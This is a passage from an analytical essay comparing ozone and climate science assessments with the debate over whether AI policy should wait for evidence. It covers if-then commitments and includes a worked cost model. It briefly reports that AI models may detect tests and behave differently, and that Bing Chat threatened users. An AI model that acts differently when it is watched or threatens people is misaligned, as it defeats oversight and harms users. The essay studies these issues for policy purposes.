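Grundmann emphasises that the Trends Panel reported after the treaty, but negotiators already had the 1985 assessment. Watson recalls that around 1980 at least six or seven assessments appeared within about two years, and that industry concentrated on the differences between them. He set out to replace them with a single assessment. A colleague employed by the British government told Watson he couldn't join a NASA project, but happily took part once the World Meteorological Organization sponsored it. None of the sponsoring agencies could review or censor the text. When the scientists met to discuss where they disagreed, Watson says, "some of the differences almost seemed to disappear".

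Watson was proud of this work and is not a neutral witness, but the dates are consistent with his account. They show that governments did not need scientists to prove harm before acting. But they don't establish whether governments would have agreed to a 50% cut in 1987 without a common document, and there is no way to test this.

Defenders can also point to the expert panels later set up under the Montreal Protocol to cover the science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The panels review the evidence periodically, and member governments can use their findings to tighten the controls. Benedick says the panels helped negotiators agree on stronger measures, and the list of controlled substances grew from 8 to more than 90. Grundmann also counts the technology panel among the reasons the treaty succeeded.

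The proof about the Antarctic ozone hole and DuPont's change of course also pushed governments in this direction, so the panels were only partly responsible. But the order of events suggests a use for a consensus body that the linear model omits. Governments can commit to a moderate measure on incomplete evidence, then use regular assessments to decide whether to strengthen it.

### Tame and wicked problems

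Grundmann explains why the same approach has not worked for climate change by using a distinction that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber drew in 1973 between tame and wicked problems. A tame problem, such as a chess puzzle that asks for checkmate in five moves, has a clear solution that everyone can recognize. A wicked problem, such as crime or poor schooling, has no agreed test of success. Governments manage it for a while, argue over what the problem is, and then manage it differently.

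Grundmann calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem. Governments could either wait or regulate the chemicals that caused it, and they could measure success by the amount of chlorine left in the atmosphere. He calls climate change a "wicked" problem and lists twelve proposed responses, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism. Some contradict one another, and he sees no prospect that scientific advisers could settle the choice. If he is right, governments would still disagree about what to do even if the IPCC did its work perfectly.

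One weakness of this theory is that ozone may look tame only because governments solved it. In 2002 Grundmann called the ozone case "anything but simple" and warned against assuming that solved problems were easy. His evidence was a forecast by Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the negotiations. About six months before the signing, Lang said that a cut of no more than 10% to 20% was feasible over the next decade.

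A problem can also be partly tame. Grundmann suggests dividing climate change into smaller tasks, such as cleaner cement, steel or electricity, each with its own measure of success. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody can yet clearly specify and bound the ways advanced systems fail, which makes AI risk as a whole look more wicked than tame.

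### How more research can deepen a dispute

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, goes further than Grundmann. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that even good research can make a political conflict worse, because it produces an "excess of objectivity". A subject like climate change involves energy, farming, public health, land use and other fields, each of which produces sound findings. Nobody can combine all these findings into one complete picture, so people have to select from them. They tend to choose the facts that matter most given their values, and more research gives every side more facts to choose from.

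His example of an experiment in the Pacific shows how this can keep an official assessment from settling a dispute. Oceanographers at Scripps planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, since sound travels faster in warmer water. Biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. The National Research Council studied the question and could neither confirm the danger nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to proceed, while the biologists took it as support for their objections. Both groups understood the report but disagreed about whether better data on warming justified an uncertain risk to whales, a question the council could not answer.

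The controversy over genetically modified crops is a similar case. Velasco and colleagues say that research on health eased it, but Sarewitz describes a bitter dispute over whether modified genes had spread into native Mexican maize. Critics from plant genetics attacked the laboratory methods of the study that reported the spread. Ecologists were more forgiving, because they cared about how genes move through a landscape. Sarewitz concludes that a scientist's discipline can favour some values over others, even when nobody has paid the scientist or asked for a particular result.

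Sarewitz proposes settling the conflict over values through politics first, so that science can then be useful. He illustrates this with the 2000 US presidential election, which depended on the count in Florida. The certified margin was 537 votes, and officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted because they seemed to show too many choices or none. A later newspaper recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid. Experts could have studied the ballots for years, but the courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure.

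The comparison is limited because Florida had a court with the authority to decide and a deadline for doing so, and no court can decide climate policy for the world. Voters could also reverse the result four years later, but a vote can't reverse the loss of an ice sheet. Sarewitz limits his claim about selective facts to cases where cause and effect are complicated or poorly established. The ozone dispute was simpler, involving a few chemicals and one kind of damage, which may be why the scientists could agree once they met.

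### What scientists should offer governments

In *When Scientists Politicize Science*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2006) argues that scientists should give policymakers a range of options instead of claiming that the evidence supports only one. A scientist who says that the data require a particular treaty gives the treaty's opponents a reason to attack the data. Pielke describes this pattern in the response to a disputed climate paper. Commentators who opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, accepted the paper's findings, and those who supported the treaty rejected them.

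Pielke and Betsill argue that governments also have to ask for advice in a form they can use. They think the 1977 ozone test worked because it specified which question researchers should answer and what officials should do with the answer. US research on acid rain went badly by comparison. In 1980 Congress created a ten-year programme that was supposed to assess policy choices as well as study the chemistry. A new director shifted it towards pure science, the first assessment came two years late, and two later ones never appeared. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, a congressional staffer called the programme's final assessment "totally irrelevant".

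Watson acted much as Pielke advises. For years he refused to say publicly whether governments should regulate CFCs, because he thought nobody would trust an assessment whose chairman had taken sides. He had no objection when Rowland, who chaired no assessment, campaigned for a ban. Grundmann thinks Rowland's role was more important than Watson's. The two leading critics of the linear model therefore give scientists different advice. Pielke wants them to widen the range of policy options, while Grundmann wants some of them to argue openly for one.

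### The price of agreement

In 2002 Grundmann also argued that the IPCC had weakened the case for climate action by working so hard for consensus. Outspoken scientists had led the ozone campaign. He argued that climate researchers who joined the IPCC instead kept to its official position, which he called the "least common denominator", and that sceptics therefore faced few equally forceful opponents in the mass media. He quotes a 1999 message in which IPCC organisers told authors to answer journalists' questions about a draft report with "no comment".

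His evidence is thin, as he partly admits when he calls the lesson speculative. He counted articles on the greenhouse effect around four climate conferences between 1995 and 2001, and found 158 in a leading German newspaper, 118 in the *Financial Times* and 83 in *The New York Times*. The counts fit his view that American attention was weak, but German and American journalists were covering the same IPCC, so its caution cannot explain the difference. Two of the conferences also took place in Germany, which may have increased German coverage.

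Agreement might also leave governments without a warning about the worst outcomes, which they need alongside the expected result when planning sea defences. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any acceleration in the flow of the great ice sheets, because the published research was too weak to support a figure. In *Science* that year, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues objected that a search for consensus can give policymakers the expected result but hide the extreme ones.

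Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err on the side of "least drama". They suggested that scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. If so, the habit begins with individual researchers, and abolishing consensus bodies would not end it. A committee could still strengthen it, since one cautious member can block a sentence that the others would accept.

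The evidence that committees understate risks is mixed. The 2007 summary did warn that larger rises were possible, although a reader who remembered only the numbers would have missed this. Understatement can also come from ignorance. The ozone models failed to predict the Antarctic hole because scientists had not yet worked out the chemistry, and more outspoken authors would have missed it too. Benedick says that the ozone models gave different and sometimes contradictory results each time researchers refined them, so successive forecasts did not err only towards caution. A fair test of the charge would compare many old projections with what later happened, and would separate the errors that committees introduced from those already in the research.

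### What the ozone case settles

The ozone case shows that governments can act before scientists agree on how much harm a danger will do, or even on whether the harm has begun. The United States banned most CFC sprays on the basis of disputed calculations. Governments with opposed interests later signed a binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol, while the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in doubt.

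The ozone record is compatible with the weaker claim that agreement helps. Negotiators in Montreal had a common assessment, and most of the later tightening came after scientists had agreed on much more. Governments may also need some minimum of shared science, such as a plausible mechanism and a common list of what remains unknown. No government restricted CFCs before Molina and Rowland gave it a reason to.

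Watson, who valued proof as much as anyone involved, later thought that each step should have come a few years earlier. The ozone case is also weak evidence on whether scientific agreement is enough to produce action, because governments did act once scientists agreed. Climate change is the harder test of that question.

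## The dispute over whether AI policy should wait for evidence

The ozone record shows that governments can act before scientists agree, but it doesn't show that they should. Much of the argument over AI is about whether governments should act or wait, a problem that the two main scientific assessments have named.

### How the assessments describe the dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on AI with thin evidence and waiting for better evidence that may come too late. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe risks on both sides. Governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Five months later, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its first report that by the time the evidence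 for a decision exists, "it might be too late" to make the decision. Its version of the dilemma includes only the risk of waiting. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies did not reach the idea independently.

Evidence lags partly because the technology advances quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Test results can also mislead, because a model may have memorised the published answers or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Many older tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

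The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists remedies such as harder tests in realistic software environments, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. But it adds that few organisations have invested enough in the harder tests, and that outsiders can check some of the methods for examining models only if companies give them deeper access.

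The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, but at the launch UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That leaves open what they should do in the meantime, and researchers have given three quite different answers.

### Build resilience and restrict little

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most sceptical answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations change their habits slowly, however fast the models improve. They take AI's risks seriously but object to heavy restrictions based on risks they call speculative.

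Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and more research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation today will reveal whether one will start in the next ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent and causes a disaster, in the same class as the asteroid. The comparison is useful but slightly favors their side, because astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and had seven years to take measurements, while nobody knows when an AI disaster might happen.

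Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of handling such doubts, which is to multiply the harm by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

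Narayanan and Kapoor do not advise governments to wait for consensus. They think experts are unlikely to agree about AI risk, because the experts' differences come from worldviews that evidence will probably not reconcile, so a government that waited for agreement might wait forever. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Many of the measures they list, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever forecast is right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw, without "the false comfort of prediction".

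Some measures do depend on the forecast. Making powerful models freely available gives more people the means of defence and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, which helps if the main danger is people misusing AI. But it would make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than humans, harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and staying ready to change course.

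*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, defines government action as extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper argues that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. An emergency order barring a company from releasing a model would have all three.

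They also doubt that such restrictions would achieve much. Controls on nuclear weapons work, though at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, they argue, governments should use that time to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

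But governments have not built this resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call the record underwhelming and blame a US federal government that struggles to legislate, fund and coordinate. Resilience also takes time. A hospital that needs three years to replace its software would still be vulnerable to an attack next year, so a policy of resilience can fail, as a ban can, if the warning comes too late.

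### Write rules that produce evidence

Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They say that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). They do not want governments to do nothing while the evidence is gathered, because policy can speed up research on the risks.

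Researchers who take this view want developers to test models before release and outside testers to check the results. They want companies to tell the public, as well as governments, how they manage risks, and they want a system for reporting harm after release. They also want legal protection for independent researchers, who often have to bypass a model's safeguards to find out whether it will help a criminal. Most companies' terms of service forbid this.

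They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can do with existing technology. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what a search engine offers, restricting the chatbot achieves little. The idea helps governments avoid blaming AI for old problems, but people can also use it to postpone rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks, which he said were still mostly hypothetical.

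The sceptics support rules that produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, transparency requirements and legal protection for researchers, and they judge a policy partly by the evidence it would generate. Yet in 2026 they noted that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety research, although people on both sides of the AI debate favoured all three. In this small example, agreement among experts on a remedy did not lead the government to act.

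### When the regulated companies hold the evidence

Casper and his co-authors agree that evidence should guide policy. But they object to setting a high standard of proof before anyone has gathered the evidence, because much of it belongs to the companies that would be regulated. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and his co-authors, Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it.

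Critics of waiting for more evidence think the available evidence tends to be reassuring even when nobody hides anything. Researchers can test a model for openly hateful sentences much more easily than they can trace its slow effects on a society. They also have no data from disasters that have not happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings. Companies also do much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

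The same paper describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. Each time, companies funded doubtful science and then said the uncertainty was too great to justify action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

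This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more evidence, but it cannot show that the demand is wrong, because all four dangers turned out to be real. A fair test would also count warnings that proved false, where insisting on evidence saved people from a useless rule. Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one camp, but they point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. Several of those authors have since disclosed such ties, and their argument must be judged on its merits regardless.

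Casper and colleagues' proposed remedy depends on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance about an ingredient can be a reason to delay banning it, but not to delay requiring labels, since people learn from them what they are eating.

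They list 15 process measures, including government registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, and prompt reports of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United Kingdom and the United States each had only one, a government institute for studying AI.

Casper and colleagues also explain why evidence may never appear if governments wait for it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an engineer's email expressing concern can lose them a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice has fewer documents to disclose later. If the law requires risk assessments and courts can compare them between competitors, careful companies gain from keeping good records.

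Critics say that the 15 measures would burden developers and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding measures. They add that if disclosure did lead to stricter rules, it would be because the evidence had persuaded legislators, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy want. The first reply is weaker than the second, because a large company can handle paperwork that a small one cannot. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registration practically negligible, but they do not estimate the cost of all 15 measures together.

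### Agreeing on a response in advance

People who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or danger is observed. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without specified safeguards if tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone who thinks this will never happen can accept the promise because they don't expect it to take effect, and someone who thinks it will happen next year can accept it because they expect it to apply soon.

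The 1977 ozone test was a commitment of this kind, written into law. AI companies have voluntarily made similar commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. That year several companies also added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A trigger that requires action until the danger has been ruled out suits a field where proof is slow.

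One weakness of promising to act once a danger appears is that somebody has to detect it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test may miss the danger and the promised measure may never take effect. The UN AI panel notes that developers set their own risk thresholds, with no standard tests and no outside verification.

The other weakness is that a company can rewrite its promise. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

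The reasoning resembles that of a student in Barrett and Dannenberg's game who expects the others to give nothing. A company that pauses alone makes the whole sacrifice, and a rival may create the danger anyway. An if-then commitment avoids the need to agree on forecasts, but it does not change who makes the sacrifice. The EPA could not abandon the 1977 test so easily, because a court could make it follow the law. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the companies' voluntary practices into legal requirements.

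### When waiting pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice between acting now and waiting depends on. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. Acting now would cost 10 and prevent the harm completely. If the government waits and the danger is real, researchers may prove it in time for the government to pay the same 10 and avoid the harm. If they don't, the loss is 200. If the danger is not real, waiting costs nothing.

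Call the cost of acting *C*, the loss *L*, the probability of danger *p*, and the chance that evidence of a real danger arrives in time *q*. Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs, on average,

*p* × [*q* × *C* + (1 − *q*) × *L*].

Waiting is cheaper when this is less than *C*, which happens when

*q* > (*L* − *C*/*p*) / (*L* − *C*).

With these numbers, waiting has a lower expected loss than acting now if the chance of timely evidence is above 100/190, or about 53%. The expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (8 + 40) = 4.8 if that chance is 80%, about half the loss of 10 from acting now, and 0.1 × (2 + 160) = 16.2 if it is 20%. If the danger has less than a 5% chance of being real, the expected loss from waiting is below 10 even if no evidence ever comes.

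Warning time affects the answer by changing *q*. If the danger is real and each year of research has a 30% chance of proving it, the chance of proof within *T* years is 1 − 0.7^*T*.

| Years left for research | Chance of evidence in time | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 1.5 | Wait |
| 5 | 83% | 4.2 | Wait |
| 3 | 66% | 7.5 | Wait |
| 2 | 51% | 10.3 | Act now |
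| 1 | 30% | 14.3 | Act now |

The danger is equally likely and equally bad in every row, and only the warning time differs. A government also has to subtract the time it needs to pass a law. If the warning time is three years and the law takes one, researchers have two years left, and the government should act now. An assessment as long as a full IPCC cycle would finish too late in most of these rows.

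Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *p*, and the example partly supports them. With two years left, a government should wait if it puts the danger at 9% and act if it puts it at 11%, but no method can estimate the danger precisely enough to distinguish the two.

The case for rules that produce evidence depends less on the estimate of *p*. Suppose disclosure and outside testing cost 1 and raise the yearly chance of proof from 30% to 50%. With two years left, *q* rises to 75%, and the average cost of waiting, including the rules, falls to 6.75. Waiting with these rules in place has the lowest average cost of the three choices for any *p* between about 2% and 16%, so people who disagree widely about the danger could still support the same rules.

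### Where the three camps part

The camps disagree partly about how easily a government can undo a mistake. The calculation assumes that none of the loss from acting can be recovered. Suppose instead that a government can recover 6 of the 10 by repealing a rule if research shows that the danger is not real, and that research is as likely to show this as to prove a real danger. With three years left, the average loss is then about 6.5 from acting now and 7.5 from waiting, so acting now becomes the better choice. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency powers would keep growing, but in one of their own examples, courts and officials later lifted restrictions that the US government had placed on encryption software because it might help criminals. Other researchers are unwilling to wait for harm to appear because it may be irreversible too.

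A measure may also fail or make things worse. If it prevented the harm only half the time, then with two years left the average loss would be 20 from acting now and about 15 from waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, so they resist acting early partly because they doubt the proposed measures.

The main disagreement is over how fast AI's effects will unfold. Someone who expects them to unfold over decades is in the top row of the table or above it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. At the lower end of that range, waiting for evidence is the worse choice. The two sides are less clearly divided over deliberate misuse. Kapoor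 and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, and they expect dangerous capabilities to spread within months of appearing. Although they agree that time is short, they favour resilience over restriction for misuse because they think restriction gains too little time.

The third assumption, behind the 30% yearly chance of proof, is that researchers can see the data they need. If companies withhold their worst results and the chance falls to 10%, even five years of waiting costs about 12.2 on average, more than acting now. This puts the argument of Casper and colleagues in numbers. Bommasani and his co-authors are more willing to demand strong evidence before strict rules because they expect disclosure and outside testing to supply it, which depends on governments requiring both.

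Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all belonged to its writing group. They worked on the same description of the evidence while disagreeing about what governments should do with it. Three months after the report appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan published their case against extraordinary intervention. Better data could narrow the dispute about speed, but governments would still have to decide how strong a justification they need before restricting what people may build.

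## What the IPCC changed in climate policy

Since 1990, governments negotiating over the climate have worked from a description of the evidence that their own delegates approved, so climate policy should show what such a description adds. According to Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), IPCC assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades. "Informed" could mean anything from supplying a treaty's terms to getting a mention in its preamble. Finding out which requires examining each decision separately to see what governments took from a report, who else was pressing them, and what they would probably have done without it.

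### The 1992 convention

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said it was certain that human activities were substantially increasing greenhouse gases and that this would warm the Earth's surface. It was much less sure of the "timing, magnitude and regional patterns" of the change. Two years later, negotiators used the same phrase in the preamble of the UN climate convention and described the expected warming in almost the same words as the IPCC.

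The IPCC had calculated that holding atmospheric carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would take an immediate cut of more than 60% in human emissions, but the negotiators did not use that figure in the convention. Its objective, which Grundmann quotes, is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" interference with the climate, and governments did not set a number for that level. They asked industrialised countries to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000, with no penalty for missing that target.

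Pressure for a climate treaty also came from outside the IPCC. In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that warming had begun, and a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The UN General Assembly backed preparations for a convention in December 1989, eight months before the IPCC finished its first report. The 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro would probably have produced some kind of climate convention without the IPCC, just as it produced a biodiversity convention without a similar panel. The IPCC may have spared the delegates an argument about whether extra carbon dioxide warms the planet.

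The US Senate approved the UN climate convention by 92 votes to 0, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the later American withdrawal. The vote committed the country to little, and Pielke (2026) points out in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States* that Congress has never passed a law turning membership of the convention into an obligation to cut emissions.

### Kyoto's targets and Kyoto's units

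In April 1995, at a meeting in Berlin, governments decided to negotiate stronger commitments for industrialised countries. That November, the IPCC approved its finding of a "discernible human influence" on the climate. The finding came too late to prompt the negotiations, which led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but early enough to affect them. American officials cited the science in July 1996 when they announced that the United States would accept binding targets.

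Countries set the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets by bargaining, not by an IPCC calculation. Industrialised countries agreed to bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Australia won permission to increase its emissions by 8%.

The Kyoto Protocol's negotiators relied on the IPCC's work to decide how emissions would be counted. A treaty that covers several gases needs a way to compare them, because a tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide but stays in the atmosphere for less time. The negotiators adopted the conversion rates in the IPCC's 1995 report, which counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the heat each gas traps over a century. They also required countries to estimate their emissions using methods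 the IPCC had accepted.

The rate used to convert methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent affects what a country has to do. If a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane a year, a rate of 21 gives a total of 142 million tonnes, and halving its methane reduces that total by about 15%. At a rate of 10, the total is 120 million tonnes and the same measure reduces it by only about 8%. Governments with large herds or leaking gas pipelines would have had good reason to argue over the rate. All the negotiators had already accepted the IPCC, and using it to set the rate instead of creating another committee probably saved them a good deal of time.

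Agreement on the science and the units did not keep the United States in the Kyoto Protocol. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. In May his staff asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the IPCC's conclusions, and in June the academy largely confirmed them, but Bush kept to his decision. As Carbon Brief explains, American opposition centred on the lack of targets for China, India and other large developing countries, and a climate assessment could not resolve that objection.

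### Who chose 1.5°C

Reuters credits IPCC findings with contributing to the 2015 Paris Agreement's aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C. Small island states deserve at least as much credit, having campaigned for that limit since before the 2009 Copenhagen conference because they feared rising seas. When governments adopted the aim, the IPCC had not yet assessed it in detail, because it had found few studies of 1.5°C for its 2014 report. Governments therefore invited the IPCC to write a special report on what the aim would involve.

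The special report, published in October 2018, found that to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from the 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Net zero means people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add.

The need for net zero follows from a fairly simple relation that the IPCC had set out in 2013. The warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted:

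warming ≈ *k* × total emissions.

In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted warms the planet by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. At that rate, an extra 0.1°C takes about 222 billion tonnes, or about six years of fossil fuel emissions at the present level. Warming continues as long as net emissions are above zero. A government that accepts any temperature limit, whether 1.5°C or 3°C, has therefore accepted that net CO2 emissions must eventually reach zero.

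Net zero was already a political goal before the IPCC's 2018 special report. The Paris Agreement calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and in 2017 Sweden legislated for net zero by 2045. The special report's effect is easier to see in Britain. In April 2018, ministers said they would wait for the report before asking their official advisers whether to tighten the existing target, an 80% cut by 2050. They asked within a week or so of its publication, and the advisers recommended net zero by 2050. Parliament made that target law in June 2019.

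School strikes and street protests had by then put ministers under pressure, but many of the protesters were quoting the same report. Without the report, Britain would probably have tightened its emissions target later, and perhaps set a different year for meeting it. Other governments adopted the goal of net zero but chose their own dates, with China promising to reach it by 2060 and India by 2070.

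A more recent case is the first "global stocktake", in which governments reviewed their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Civillini (2024), in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk*, writes that the IPCC's sixth assessment played a prominent role in the stocktake, and that in December 2023 governments then agreed for the first time to begin "transitioning away from fossil fuels". The 60% figure of 1990 had already made clear the need to burn less fossil fuel, so the 33-year delay was not due to a lack of science.

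### A percentage for the Dutch courts

The IPCC's most traceable effect may be on the Netherlands. In 2013 a Dutch environmental group, the Urgenda Foundation, sued the government for doing too little about climate change. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had expected a cut of at most 17%. It appealed twice, and in December 2019 the Supreme Court upheld the order on the basis of the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

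The 25% figure came from the IPCC's 2007 report, which estimated that industrialised countries as a group would have to cut their emissions to 25% to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020 to keep greenhouse gases near a fairly safe level. The judges took the lower end of the range. The government could hardly attack that figure, because it accepted the IPCC's science and had endorsed the range in UN talks. The range appeared in a chapter of the report and not in the summary that delegates approve line by line, so the judges relied on text that governments had accepted without debating the wording.

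Without the range, the judges could still have found that the government had a duty to protect its citizens, but they would have had trouble saying how large a cut that duty required. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, but the pandemic and a mild winter helped, so the ruling caused only part of the reduction.

An American case shows how much the outcome depended on the law. Four weeks after the Dutch ruling, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by 21 young people who wanted the US government to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The judges accepted the evidence that climate change was dangerous and that federal policy had contributed to it, but they thought a court had no power to order the remedy. The Dutch judges had the same scientific reports and also a legal rule that let them act on the evidence.

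### The finding behind American car standards

The US Clean Air Act is another law that makes regulation depend on scientific findings. As Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act. It directed the EPA to determine, from the science, whether they endanger public health or welfare. In 2009 the agency found that six of them do. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for greenhouse gas limits on vehicles under three successive administrations. The test closely resembles the one Congress wrote for ozone in 1977, and it works as an if-then commitment, since the EPA must regulate if it finds a danger.

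The EPA based its finding on assessments by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council. Industry groups and several states argued in court that the agency had delegated its judgement to outsiders. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2012, ruling that an agency may rely on existing reviews of the evidence without repeating the research. The IPCC helped, but two of the three sources were American, so the EPA could probably have reached the same finding if the IPCC had never existed, though not without some organised review of the science.

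### Emissions since 1990

Despite these cases, fossil carbon dioxide emissions have grown by about two thirds since the IPCC's first report in 1990. They were nearly 23 billion tonnes that year, and the 2025 edition of the Global Carbon Budget, an annual count by an international group of scientists, projected a record 38.1 billion tonnes for 2025. Carbon dioxide in the air, measured at Mauna Loa, rose by about 1.2 ppm a year between 1959 and 1990 and by about 2.1 ppm a year between 1990 and 2025. About 65% of the measured rise came after the IPCC's first report.

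Global emissions alone cannot show whether the IPCC made a difference, because nobody has observed what they would have been without it. The global total also combines opposite trends. The European Union's emissions have fallen by more than a third since 1990, while China's carbon dioxide emissions have more than quadrupled. Both governments approved the same reports, so the reports cannot explain why one total fell and the other rose.

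The treaties are no better as evidence, because governments tend to sign up to what they already intend to do. Grundmann notes that some European governments had been promoting fuel-efficient cars and better-insulated houses since the oil crisis of the 1970s. A country could later count the resulting emissions cuts towards a climate target, even though it had made them to save oil.

Projections of future warming come a little closer to measuring policy, since they estimate the warming that would follow from what governments have promised or enacted. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that expected warming this century had fallen from 3–3.5°C at the time of the Paris Agreement to 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. The fall is partly due to cheaper solar panels and batteries. Their prices fell partly because of subsidies that governments justified by climate science,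 so nobody can neatly separate the effects of policy from those of cheaper technology.

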